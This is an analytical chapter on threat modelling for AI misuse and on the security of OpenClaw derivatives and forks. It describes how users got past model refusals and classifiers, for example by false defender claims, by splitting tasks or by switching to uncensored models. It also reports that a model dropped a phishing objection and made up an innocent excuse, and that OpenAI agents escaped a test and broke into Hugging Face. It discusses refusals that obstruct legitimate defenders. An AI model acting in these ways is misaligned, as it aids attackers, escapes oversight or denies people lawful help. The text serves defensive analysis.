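A user's budget can mislead threat modellers because some users steal their access. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen API keys, credentials that let a customer's software call a model at the customer's expense. The thief gets free computing power, and the activity appears under the key owner's name.

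The number of accounts rarely matches the number of people using them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links several ChatGPT accounts used to work on malware to one Russian-speaking operator. Conversely, one account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

A user's patience is how many refusals they will tolerate before giving up. One AI lab sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning, then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. A user's alternatives are what they would use if the service refused, such as another company's model, a model on their own computer or human labour.

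A case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, shows how these traits become an entry. A scam network, very likely in Cambodia, ran a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. It used OpenAI's models to write adverts, to run a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and to translate messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "tasks". Some of the workers made little effort to hide. When they asked ChatGPT for tax advice, they gave their occupation as "scammer". An operator could write:

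An organised group with paid staff uses several accounts to write and translate messages that persuade people outside the service to send money. The staff have little technical skill, but they work daily and can open new accounts. If banned, the group can use another model or human translators. Most of the messages look like ordinary flirting or customer service when read on their own. Signs of this misuse include lists of targets, payment demands and the same script in many chats. We assume that we keep conversations long enough to compare them.

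The defence depends on the group's traits. A ban would solve most of the operator's problem if the group had only one account and no way to open another. But this group has many accounts and decent alternatives, so the operator has to find the whole group and should expect it to continue elsewhere.

### What the operators' reports contain

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much more capable user. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group was attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It had built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of the model. Each job looked legitimate on its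 own. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People still chose the targets and decided what to steal. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs, so the model mainly contributed labour and speed.

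The results were more modest than those percentages suggest. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. A model's share of the work also doesn't show how much less the group would have achieved without it.

By September 2026, Anthropic was finding similar methods among every kind of attacker it investigated. A hacktivist with stolen keys got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, then built a search engine to look up a political movement's supporters by name. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. A Chinese app studio ran more than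 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 Claude-powered personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

The model can contribute little to an influence campaign. OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single prompt from Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. The most popular post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The difference in followers explains the gap in views better than anything in the text.

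The operators found these users in several ways. GTG-1002 stood out because it sustained thousands of requests at a rate of several per second. One blocked request led Anthropic to a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. Outside investigators alerted the company to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Other users exposed themselves by using the assistant for routine paperwork. One person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on covert operations, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another influence campaign whose work reports revealed how it tried to avoid detection.

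These reports cover only the misuse that companies caught and chose to publish, and outsiders can't check most of the details. Even the companies can't confirm some figures. In the dating scam, the estimates of hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day come from what the scammers typed, which OpenAI could not verify.

### Controls from sign-up to ban

Before the operator sees any request, it can check the user's email address, payment card and network address, and it may ask for proof of identity. These account checks stop people who don't try to hide and make it harder to use the service from a blocked country. They fail against resellers, who, according to Anthropic, create thousands of accounts with throwaway email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appear to come from ordinary homes. Stolen API keys bypass the checks because the account belongs to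 a real customer who has already passed them.

Trained refusals are part of the model, which learns to decline some requests based on what it can see in the conversation, including the user's stated reasons. This can stop openly harmful requests. In the Central African case, Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. But the model usually can't check whether the user's reasons are true.

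Cisco Talos found that most of the users in its logs got past refusals without any sophisticated technique. Often they only had to claim that they owned the system under attack, or that the work was for a security contest or a bug bounty (a programme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws). Others split the work into harmless-looking pieces or described it in neutral language. In one log, the model objected that a mass-mailing plan was close to phishing, but dropped the objection when the user claimed that the recipients were members of his own old website. It also made up an innocent explanation for files named after other companies. In another log, the model had already written a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic before it began to resist the user's requests.

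Talos gives no refusal rate, and its logs contain little about people who gave up at the first refusal, since those people would have left fewer records. The findings therefore don't show how many casual users refusals deter, but they do show that a persistent user can get past refusals without much expertise. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) quotes Cisco's Biasini as telling companies, "Don't trust model guardrails." That is sound advice for a company defending its network, because the company can't control which model an attacker uses.

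Classifiers are separate models that check a request before the assistant answers it, or check the answer before the user sees it. They work best when the forbidden content is easy to recognise. The request that exposed the virologists' platform was for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every exchange connected with it. Another researcher, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, could get help only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among the company's weakest models and have looser safeguards.

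A classifier fails to catch misuse when the text it checks looks harmless. In the dating-app case, the instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app. The studio was charging users for conversations it had advertised as fully human, but no single exchange revealed this.

Operators stack these controls, but the combined miss rate is the product of the individual miss rates only if the controls fail independently. Suppose that three filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of harmful requests get past all three, which is 10 out of every 10,000. If all three miss the same requests, the second and third filters add nothing, and 1,000 get through. Even a partial overlap removes most of the benefit. If half of each filter's misses are requests that all three miss, and the other misses are independent,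 the combined miss rate is just over 5 per cent.

The cases suggest that refusals and classifiers miss much of the same misuse. They rely on much the same text, so a task that looks harmless by itself can pass all of them. A fourth filter of this kind would probably help less than a control that uses different information, such as an account's activity over a week.

Monitoring across conversations can connect requests that a user has spread over many sessions, or accounts that share a script or a payment card. OpenAI says it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". This delays detection because patterns take time to form. GTG-1002 had launched its campaign before its activity triggered detection. Monitoring also requires stored text, but the virologists' platform used a service with zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep the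 conversations.

Monitoring is even harder because misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations involve misuse. A detector with 90 per cent recall catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 innocent conversations, it adds 9,999 false alarms. About one in 112 of the 10,089 flags is then real, and reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

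Running a second, equally accurate detector on the flagged conversations would leave about 181 flags, 81 of them real cases, if the two detectors' errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because security research that sets off one detector is likely to set off the other. Grouping flags by account may help more, since serious misuse tends to continue for a long time. The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, which gave investigators many chances to notice.

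Once investigators are confident, they can ban the account. A ban immediately disrupts an operation that depends on the service, but only if the service's operator also finds the linked accounts. Anthropic spent ten days tracing GTG-1002 and banned accounts as it found them. The developer of the virologists' platform was back within days of a ban. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using fake accounts to train its own models on Claude's answers, and reports that Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts when it lost the first. If the user has a stolen key, cancelling it interrupts the real customer's service, and the thief can switch to another key.

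The last control is to restrict the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users. An operator can block whole areas of biology or hacking on its strongest model for everyone else. Vetting addresses who is asking and why, which classifiers can't determine. Anthropic's classifier let through most of two projects on toxins and venoms, because the same work could lead to painkillers or to poisons. The company concluded that vetted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

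Some evidence suggests that restrictions work. Apart from one case of copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos-class models in the period its September report covers. The Chinese lab Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker. But Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and Zhipu's switch moved the problem to another company.

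Vetting can fail too. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days while looking for a way to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attempts to reach the model all failed, but suppliers and testers with special access are now obvious targets. Genuine scientists may also not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

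### Where banned users go

In mid-October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models. As far as OpenAI could find, the campaign achieved little, and some of its videos got fewer than ten views. Since the campaign went ahead anyway, there is no reason to credit the refusal for its poor results.

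Cisco Talos saw the switch to another model more directly. A Spanish-speaking user had built a hacking agent on OpenClaw to attack small apps inside the Telegram messaging service. The first model resisted, so the user moved to an uncensored model, one without the usual refusals, and it did the work quickly. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database containing records of over 1,300 users. The user kept the agent's instructions and memory and replaced only the model.

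How much a ban achieves depends on the task. A local model can write flirtatious messages and look for flaws in small apps, so banning a user who does these things mainly slows them down. The labs that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning had no substitute, and they went to great trouble to get back in. The bird-flu researcher is somewhere in between, because the classifiers left only weaker models available, and Anthropic judged those models' help to be mainly clerical. An operator should therefore compare the service with the user's next-best option. The same comparison is the basis for ranking misuse by the harm the service adds.

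A ban can help the victims even when it doesn't stop the attacker. Anthropic used what it learned about GTG-1002 to warn the affected organisations, brief the authorities and improve its detection. It could do so because the attackers' requests had passed through its servers.

When a user moves to a local model, the operator no longer sees the requests or the list of targets. Often the operator could already see only part of the user's work. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences, with targets in Taiwan, was also running a self-hosted model. The Yemeni rocket group kept the simulation toolkit it had built after the ban, because the toolkit worked offline. Some criminal chatbots, including certain variants of WormGPT, only resell access to a hosted model, so they are still within an operator's reach.

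An early ban may warn a group whose other accounts are still unknown, so operators have a reason to investigate first. But waiting lets the attacks continue. Banning GTG-1002's accounts one by one during the investigation was a reasonable compromise because intrusions were under way.

### The cost to legitimate users

If the detector in the earlier calculation blocked conversations automatically, it would interrupt about 111 innocent ones for every real case it stopped. Most of the people wrongly interrupted would be those whose ordinary work looks like misuse, such as security testers and virologists.

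Even someone with the full logs can struggle to tell authorised security testing from misuse. Cisco Talos describes a bug-bounty hunter who gave the model a list of permitted targets and strict rules, and got more than 40 findings with no sign of bad intent. But it also describes a Brazilian tester who seemed to be doing real consultancy work, and who later tried passwords on a server after acknowledging that it didn't belong to the target. Talos could not say whether some of the people it studied had a client or had invented one to persuade the model. An operator that has to decide within seconds, from a single conversation, will be worse at telling the two apart.

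Refusals can also hinder people who are under attack. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this the "safety penalty". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the forensic data, its main cloud model refused. Evidence of an attack contains the attacker's commands and code, so a filter can misclassify it as an attack. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* warns that such refusals slow down defenders while their adversaries work without limits.

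This is a serious objection, because the burden falls more heavily on defenders. An attacker can lie about their purpose, buy a stolen key or change models, while a company's security team is less free to do any of these during an emergency. But an exception for anyone who claims to be a defender would have let in GTG-1002, which made that claim. The operator needs to collect some evidence of who the user is before the emergency.

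Vetted access is the best answer available, but it favours large hospitals and security firms, which can prove what they do. Independent researchers, students and scientists in countries the service doesn't cover may be unable to, even if their work is just as legitimate. Talos urges security teams towards "operational sovereignty" instead, so that a provider's restrictions can't delay a response. The obvious way for them to get it is to run an open-weight model on their own machines, as some attackers already do.

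## Derivatives that inherit old flaws and add new ones

Many people who run an assistant on their own computer install a derivative of the original project that someone else has made smaller, easier to set up or better suited to the chat apps they use. A derivative can leave its users less safe than the original would, even when its makers mean well.

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 50 forks, rewrites and projects inspired by OpenClaw appeared within three months of its sudden success. The four most popular community versions all appeared within a fortnight.

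### What carries over

A repackager puts the finished OpenClaw program inside another product, often with a simpler installer, a new interface and some extra features. Everything in OpenClaw carries over, including flaws nobody has found yet, although the repackager may change the default settings. When someone finds a flaw, the repackager usually has to wait for upstream to fix it.

A fork inherits OpenClaw's flaws, except in the parts of the code its maintainer has replaced. The maintainer can repair the code without waiting for anyone, but merging OpenClaw's fixes becomes harder as the two versions diverge.

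A rewrite keeps only the assistant's design and implements it in new code, often in another programming language. It doesn't automatically inherit the original's coding mistakes or the fixes for them. It still takes in messages and web pages from strangers and still has access to files and the command line, so it faces most of the same threats.

A derivative's threat model should state whether it is a repackaging of OpenClaw or a rewrite. The first thing to ask about a repackaging is which version of OpenClaw it contains, but that question doesn't apply to a rewrite. According to Li and colleagues, the most prominent early derivatives were rewrites in Python, Rust, Go and TypeScript. Repackaging is also common, especially among products for people who don't want to configure OpenClaw themselves.

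### A search for flaws in ten derivatives

The most detailed account of how derivatives become unsafe is *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis*, published on 19 May 2026 by 360 Vulnerability Research Institute, part of the Chinese security company 360. The institute used its own AI agent to look for flaws in OpenClaw and ten derivatives. The agent compared each product's components with records of known vulnerabilities, which can reveal outdated parts. It also read the code and traced data between files to find unreported flaws.

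The institute confirmed 23 flaws, four in OpenClaw and 19 in the derivatives, with at least one in every product. It rated two as critical, ten as high and eleven as medium. Both critical flaws were in an assistant called CoPaw and let an attacker run commands remotely. The institute reported all 23 to the products' makers and to Chinese vulnerability databases. It describes three ways that derivatives become unsafe.

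The first is an outdated upstream component left in the package. One business product contained a version of OpenClaw with a known flaw in its access checks. After a program logged in from an address on the private network, OpenClaw accepted other requests from that address without checking who had sent them. An attacker could also fake the address. A patched version existed, but the product's developers hadn't included it. The institute adds that developers who have customised OpenClaw heavily may put off updating because a new version could break their changes.

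A derivative can also add a feature with its own vulnerability. One repackager let the agent control a web browser through a service running on the user's computer. The service didn't check who was connecting, so any malicious page the user visited could take control of the agent's browser. The attacker could then steal a login token and take over the account. This attack resembles the one-click takeover of OpenClaw, but an upstream update would not have fixed the flaw, because the vulnerable service was never part of OpenClaw.

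The third route is a rewrite that repeats the original's mistakes. One rewritten assistant had a filter to stop the agent from opening addresses on the owner's machine or private network. But the same address can be written in several ways, and the filter missed one. OpenClaw's developers had already published several advisories about similar gaps. Another rewrite didn't check the names of files arriving through a chat app, so an attacker could write files outside the assistant's folder. OpenClaw once had a similar flaw that let attackers read files.

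The institute concludes that projects with the same design end up with the same blind spots. That is plausible, but these two examples are weak evidence for it. Incomplete address filters and unchecked file names are common mistakes in ordinary web software, and the institute didn't compare the rewrites with unrelated programs. The developers might have made the same mistakes even if they had never seen OpenClaw.

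*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from an examination of OpenClaw and three similar assistants, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four gave the model trusted and untrusted text in one shared context. They also enforced file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming data, so an attacker who takes over that code may be able to bypass the rules. These weaknesses are part of the design, so a developer who copies the design will reproduce them even without making a coding error.

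### Defences that became entry points

Some developers knew about OpenClaw's problems and added protections, but 360 Vulnerability Research Institute found ways around these too. One assistant gave access to new users who entered a six-digit pairing code. There are only a million such codes, so the developers blocked any client that guessed too often. But the server identified each client by an address that the client itself supplied. An attacker could change this address before reaching the limit, keep guessing until a code worked, and receive a token that allowed them to change settings or run commands. The attack mainly threatens servers that are open to the internet, because browsers don't let a web page fake this address.

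Another assistant scanned every skill before activating it, but its feature for restoring user data from a backup file could overwrite a skill that had already passed the scan. An attacker could put malicious code in the backup and wait for the assistant to use the skill.

The institute presents both as new defences that became entry points. The description fits the pairing system, which gave powerful tokens to anyone who guessed a code. It fits the scanner less well, because the attacker got in through the restore feature and removing the scanner would have made nobody safer. Checking one path does little if another leads to the same files, so a tester should list every way of changing a skill, including updates and backups, and try each one.

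The study as a whole warrants caution. 360 sells security products, and the report repeatedly praises the agent that found the flaws. The institute gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't say how much effort went into each product. It also anonymised the cases, which protects users while developers prepare fixes but prevents outsiders from checking the explanations against the code.

The counts don't show which products are safer. Nanobot had seven of the 19 flaws in derivatives, but the agent may have examined it more thoroughly. QClaw had only one, of medium severity, yet *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found that about 55 per cent of the attacks on it succeeded. The institute doesn't say how many flaws arose by each route, so its cases are good evidence that all three routes exist, but not of which one matters most.

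### The patch gap

When upstream developers publish a fix, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new, though the advisory often identifies it already. Users of a derivative remain exposed until its maker has merged the fix, tested it and released a new version. This delay is called the patch gap. Security researchers use the term "one-day vulnerability" for a flaw that is publicly known but still unpatched in some product.

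SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's developers released a fix for the one-click takeover on 29 January, three days before the researchers disclosed the flaw. The fix was incomplete, and a further release had to close a way around the sandbox. A derivative whose maintainer merged only the first fix would still have had the sandbox flaw. In February, many people were still running older versions of OpenClaw, and attackers were still exploiting them.

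A published flaw can also help people find others. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) gave a search tool one known OpenClaw flaw, in which the approval system missed commands hidden inside quotation marks. The tool then found a similar flaw in nearby code and an authorisation flaw in a different part of OpenClaw, though it sometimes searched irrelevant code. This search covered only OpenClaw, but an attacker could try the same approach on a derivative, including a rewrite that never contained the original flaw.

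A simple way to compare the harm from slow patching is to multiply the number of installations by the number of days they stay unpatched. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Version | Installations | Days unpatched | Installation-days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 |
| Maintained fork | 30,000 | 30 | 900,000 |
| Neglected fork | 5,000 | 365 | 1,825,000 |

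The neglected fork has the fewest users, about 11 per cent of the total, but accounts for about 66 per cent of the exposure. Cutting those users' wait for the fix from 365 days to 180 would reduce total exposure by 925,000 installation-days, compared with only 20,000 if upstream's users updated after one day instead of three. An upstream project that measures only how quickly its own users update will therefore miss most of the exposure.

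The calculation assumes that every unpatched day is equally dangerous, which may be wrong. If attackers use the flaw only in the first week after the fix appears, the exposure is 30,000 installation-days for upstream, 210,000 for the maintained fork and 35,000 for the neglected one, so the maintained fork matters most. The neglected fork overtakes it only if attackers keep using the flaw for more than 180 days. That seems likely for a flaw that attackers can scan the internet for automatically, and less likely for one that takes work to exploit on each machine.

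### How fixes reach forks in practice

Studies of how fixes spread mostly concern older kinds of software, but they give some idea of what to expect. The largest, *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025), used a public archive of source code to find forks, including those on other websites, that share part of their history with a vulnerable project. Starting from 7,162 projects with known vulnerabilities, it found 1.7 million forks whose latest version appeared to lack at least one fix.

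That number greatly overstates the danger to users. Most forks are personal copies or inactive, and only 1,364 of the 1.7 million had more than 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity on GitHub) and more than ten forks of their own. The automatic method can also miss fixes that a maintainer copied by hand without leaving the usual record, and only 41 per cent of its warnings were right in the sample the researchers checked.

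The researchers used a better automatic check to rule out cases where the fix was present, then read the code for the remaining 195 combinations of a fork and a serious vulnerability. The fix was missing in 135. Two neglected forks accounted for over half of the 195, but the result changed little without them. A missing fix doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit the flaw, because the fork may never use the affected code. The researchers contacted the maintainers and got 13 replies, nine of which confirmed the vulnerability. Sony's fork of the Linux kernel for its Xperia phones had a fix within days. But most of the maintainers who replied said they lacked the resources to keep up, so telling them about the flaw didn't solve the problem.

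Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied 3,820 active forks of popular projects and timed individual changes from when a programmer wrote them until the last fork to adopt them had done so. Waiting for forks to adopt the change made up 72.9 per cent of the total time, far more than waiting for upstream's maintainers to review it. Frequent merging didn't always keep forks up to date, as 414 of them had merged upstream changes more than 1,000 times and were still over ten days behind on average.

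The median total delay of about three days covers only changes that forks eventually adopted, because a change that never arrives has no delay to measure. It therefore excludes the cases where a fork never adopts a fix, which leave users exposed for longest.

Forks that have developed separately for years are much slower to adopt patches. *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks* (2024) examines Neovim, a text editor that split from the older editor Vim. Neovim's developers took a median of 37 days to bring over a patch, and more than a quarter of the security patches took over three months. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) reports delays of several months to a few years for five cryptocurrencies based on Bitcoin's code. The timing suggests that some developers imported Bitcoin's changes at regular intervals, regardless of how urgent each fix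 was.

Fixes made in a fork can also fail to reach the original project or other forks. Zhu and colleagues checked 153 cases in which a fork had made a security-related change that another version might need. In 83 of them, the upstream project or a related fork still lacked the change. Some of these cases involved weak build settings rather than holes that an attacker could use directly, but the results show that the original isn't always the safest version.

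Nobody seems to have done an equally broad study of AI assistants. OpenClaw's derivatives could do worse than these older projects because OpenClaw changes so quickly, or better because AI tools can help with merging. Zhu and colleagues cite a tool that could automatically transfer 42.3 per cent of Vim's patches to Neovim. That would save a maintainer a lot of work, but a person would still have to handle the rest.

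### What upstream can do

Upstream can help most directly by warning the makers of known derivatives before it publishes a fix, so that everyone can release it on the same day. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute notes that repackagers of OpenClaw often have no channel for receiving such warnings. A private mailing list would suit them, because they are usually identifiable companies with products to update. But each new member makes a leak more likely, and someone who wants to attack OpenClaw's users could create a small fork to join. Upstream also can't warn people it doesn't know about. Lefeuvre and colleagues found potentially vulnerable forks on 312 hosting sites, and their method can't cover private code.

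Automatically contacting thousands of maintainers is a poor substitute. When Zhu and colleagues sent 73 proposed changes to other projects, GitHub's anti-abuse systems restricted their accounts. Only three had been merged when they wrote their paper. Maintainers also have reason to distrust unsolicited code, since an attacker could send malicious changes the same way.

Anyone can read public advisories, including the maintainers of unknown forks, but OpenClaw publishes too many for a small fork to keep up with. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 that were published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, or nearly six a day. One person maintaining a fork in the evenings can't assess 40 advisories a week. For 130 of the 602, the paper found no record of the code change that fixed the flaw, even using the OSV database. A fork's maintainer with the same problem would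 know that something was wrong but not which change to copy.

Advisories also describe upstream's versions, which may not match a fork's own version numbers. OSV checks only upstream's history, so a search for a version that exists only in the fork can wrongly return no vulnerabilities. For a rewrite, an advisory is useful only if it explains the mistake well enough for developers to look for it in different code. They can test for a flaw described as "The filter missed private addresses written in another format", but not for one described only as "Fixed in version 2026.1.30".

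A signed release lets a repackager check that a component came from upstream and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is up to date. The outdated version of OpenClaw in the business product could have had a valid signature. Forks and rewrites need their own signatures, because upstream's no longer applies once someone has changed the code.

Upstream's developers could make fixes easier to adopt by separating the security code from the rest. If the address filter were a small library, a fork could import it instead of keeping an edited copy. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot alert developers when a library they use has a known vulnerability, but a maintainer who has copied the code usually has to track vulnerabilities by hand. Separating the security code would probably help ordinary forks more than any other change upstream could make to its own code.

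It would do less for forks that have already diverged. Lefeuvre and colleagues had to exclude 43 per cent of one set of possible cases because the fork no longer contained a file that the fix changed. *BlockScope* (2022) describes the opposite problem in Bitcoin SV, a cryptocurrency whose developers had kept such an old copy of Bitcoin's code that a newer patch didn't fit. A rewrite in Rust or Go can't easily use a library written for OpenClaw's TypeScript code. Even a good filter protects only the requests that pass through it, so a new feature that opens web pages another way would bypass it.

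Upstream can publish tests that also work on the rewrites. For the address filter, the test could be a list of addresses that an assistant must refuse to open, in a format that works with any programming language. A developer who ran such a test would have found the gap in the rewritten assistant within minutes. Attackers could read the list too, but they would learn little that wasn't already in the advisories. The tests can't find flaws in features that upstream doesn't have, and a maintainer who has lost interest won't run them.

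These measures do little for the users of a neglected fork, who may have most of the exposure. Someone has to tell those users to switch, and the upstream maintainers have no list of them.

### Forks that aim to be safer

Not every derivative is less safe than the original. Some developers copy or redesign OpenClaw because they think it is too risky. They can improve on it by removing features, restricting what the agent may do, keeping the code small enough for one person to read, or running the whole assistant inside a protective layer.

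Small size is the weakest of these claims. Pirch and colleagues, who chose Nanobot to represent assistants with minimal code, point out that a small program is easier to audit but doesn't automatically isolate its parts from one another. If a short program has access to everything, a flaw in it can do as much damage as one in a longer program.

The choice of programming language also helps less than it may seem to. Li and colleagues place ZeroClaw, a rewrite in Rust, one step above OpenClaw on their security scale because Rust prevents many memory errors. But 360 Vulnerability Research Institute lists a high-severity flaw in ZeroClaw's authentication, and Rust can't stop a developer from writing an access check that tests the wrong thing. Li and colleagues also suggest TrustClaw, which adds a sandbox, to people who want maximum security. But TrustClaw's code isn't public, and their ratings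 rely on documentation and lists of features, so the rating isn't evidence that the features work as described.

The evidence for SeClaw, a reduced version of OpenClaw with added defences, is stronger because independent researchers attacked it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that when both systems ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 70 per cent of attacks succeeded against OpenClaw and 22 per cent against SeClaw. Part of the improvement came from removing features, such as the ability of skills to load plug-ins that run with the assistant's full privileges. This is a good way to make software safer for people who don't need those features, but users who do may reinstall them or go back to OpenClaw.

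The benefit also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, about 22 per cent of attacks succeeded on every version tested, so SeClaw's protections made almost no difference. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeClaw did worse than the original against some kinds of attack, including prompt injection. Any claim that a fork is safer should therefore include the model used in the test, and an owner who changes the model can't assume the result still holds.

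People who want to keep OpenClaw can add protections without switching to a fork. Adversa AI offers SecureClaw, a free add-on that runs 55 checks on an installation and teaches the agent to recognise attacks. Adversa's founder told SecurityWeek that it doesn't solve prompt injection but makes it "significantly harder". With an add-on, unlike a fork, the owner can still install OpenClaw's updates as soon as they appear.

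A hardened fork has a patch gap like any other, and its extra changes can slow merging. Before choosing one, an owner should check how long its maintainers took to adopt the last few serious upstream fixes. A fork with strong isolation may be worth a short delay, because the isolation can limit the damage from flaws that nobody has fixed yet. That advantage is much harder to rely on after several months without updates.

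Sometimes the safest version is the one that is still maintained. Zhu and colleagues describe a serious flaw found in 2025 in a family of Rust libraries for unpacking archive files. The most widely used fork, tokio-tar, had no active maintainer and was not going to be fixed. Many of its users hadn't noticed that maintenance had stopped. They had to move to a newer fork, astral-tokio-tar, whose maintainers had fixed the flaw.

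## Copies made to remove restrictions or infect their users

Some people copy an assistant to do harm, either by removing its restrictions or by infecting its users. An unrestricted copy helps its user do things the original would refuse or hinder, such as writing scam messages. The user chooses it knowingly, and the victims are other people. An infected copy harms the person who installs it, usually by stealing passwords. That person thinks it is the real assistant or an improved version.

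A threat model needs separate entries for unrestricted copies and infected ones because the defences differ. A public warning protects people about to install an infected copy, but it may advertise an unrestricted one. A model's provider can cut off an unrestricted copy that depends on its servers, but this does not stop an infected copy from stealing passwords. The two aims overlap when criminals advertise an unrestricted copy and deliver malware instead.

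### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. The tool runs on the user's computer and sends requests to Anthropic's hosted models. Anthropic normally distributes it in a compressed form that is hard to read. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* explains that version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file for turning compressed code back into readable code. The file pointed to an unprotected archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the company blamed human error in packaging and said no sensitive customer data or credentials had leaked.

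The leak exposed the harness. The security company Zscaler puts it at about 513,000 lines in 1,906 files, including the system prompts, the permission logic, the memory system and the code that calls tools. The leak did not include the model's weights, Anthropic's safety pipelines or any user data. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the harness provides some of Claude Code's guardrails. In the earlier table's terms, people who copied the code got roughly what they would get from a public project, without the hosted model or the monitoring.

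Anthropic never chose to publish this code, and Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025. So a company with a closed harness shouldn't assume that attackers haven't read its code. Zscaler warns that the source makes it easier to exploit known flaws, including some that let a malicious project run commands on the computer of anyone who opens it. Kilo, which makes a rival coding tool, replies that anyone can audit public code. But it concedes that closed software gets this scrutiny all at once when it leaks, while an open project is reviewed gradually. In the short term, that probably favours attackers.

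### How many copies, and how many takedowns

Developers mirrored the code across GitHub within hours, but published fork counts conflict. Kilo reports 82,000 forks of the main mirror before the takedowns. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a post on the personal blog wshoffner.dev, gives over 41,500 forks by the time Anthropic withdrew the package. The two counts may come from different times. GitHub then disabled about 8,100 repositories, which it treated as one fork network (a group of repositories linked by forking). A mirror with 82,000 forks should belong to a network of at least that size, so GitHub's figure is hard to reconcile with Kilo's.

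None of these numbers measures how many people ran the code, because many forks go unused and people can download the files directly without creating a fork.

Anthropic used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law under which copyright holders can ask a website to remove copies of their work. Since *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub has disabled a repository's forks only if the notice explicitly includes them. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Anthropic claimed in its notice that most of the forks infringed as much as the original, so GitHub disabled the original repository and all its forks.

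That network also contained forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which the company had invited people to use. One developer lost a fork in which he had only edited a skill. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said such removals were unintentional. According to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak With 8,000 Copyright Takedowns*, the company cut the notice back to one repository and 96 forks, about 1 per cent of the 8,100 repositories GitHub had disabled. The larger figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many repositories contained leaked code.

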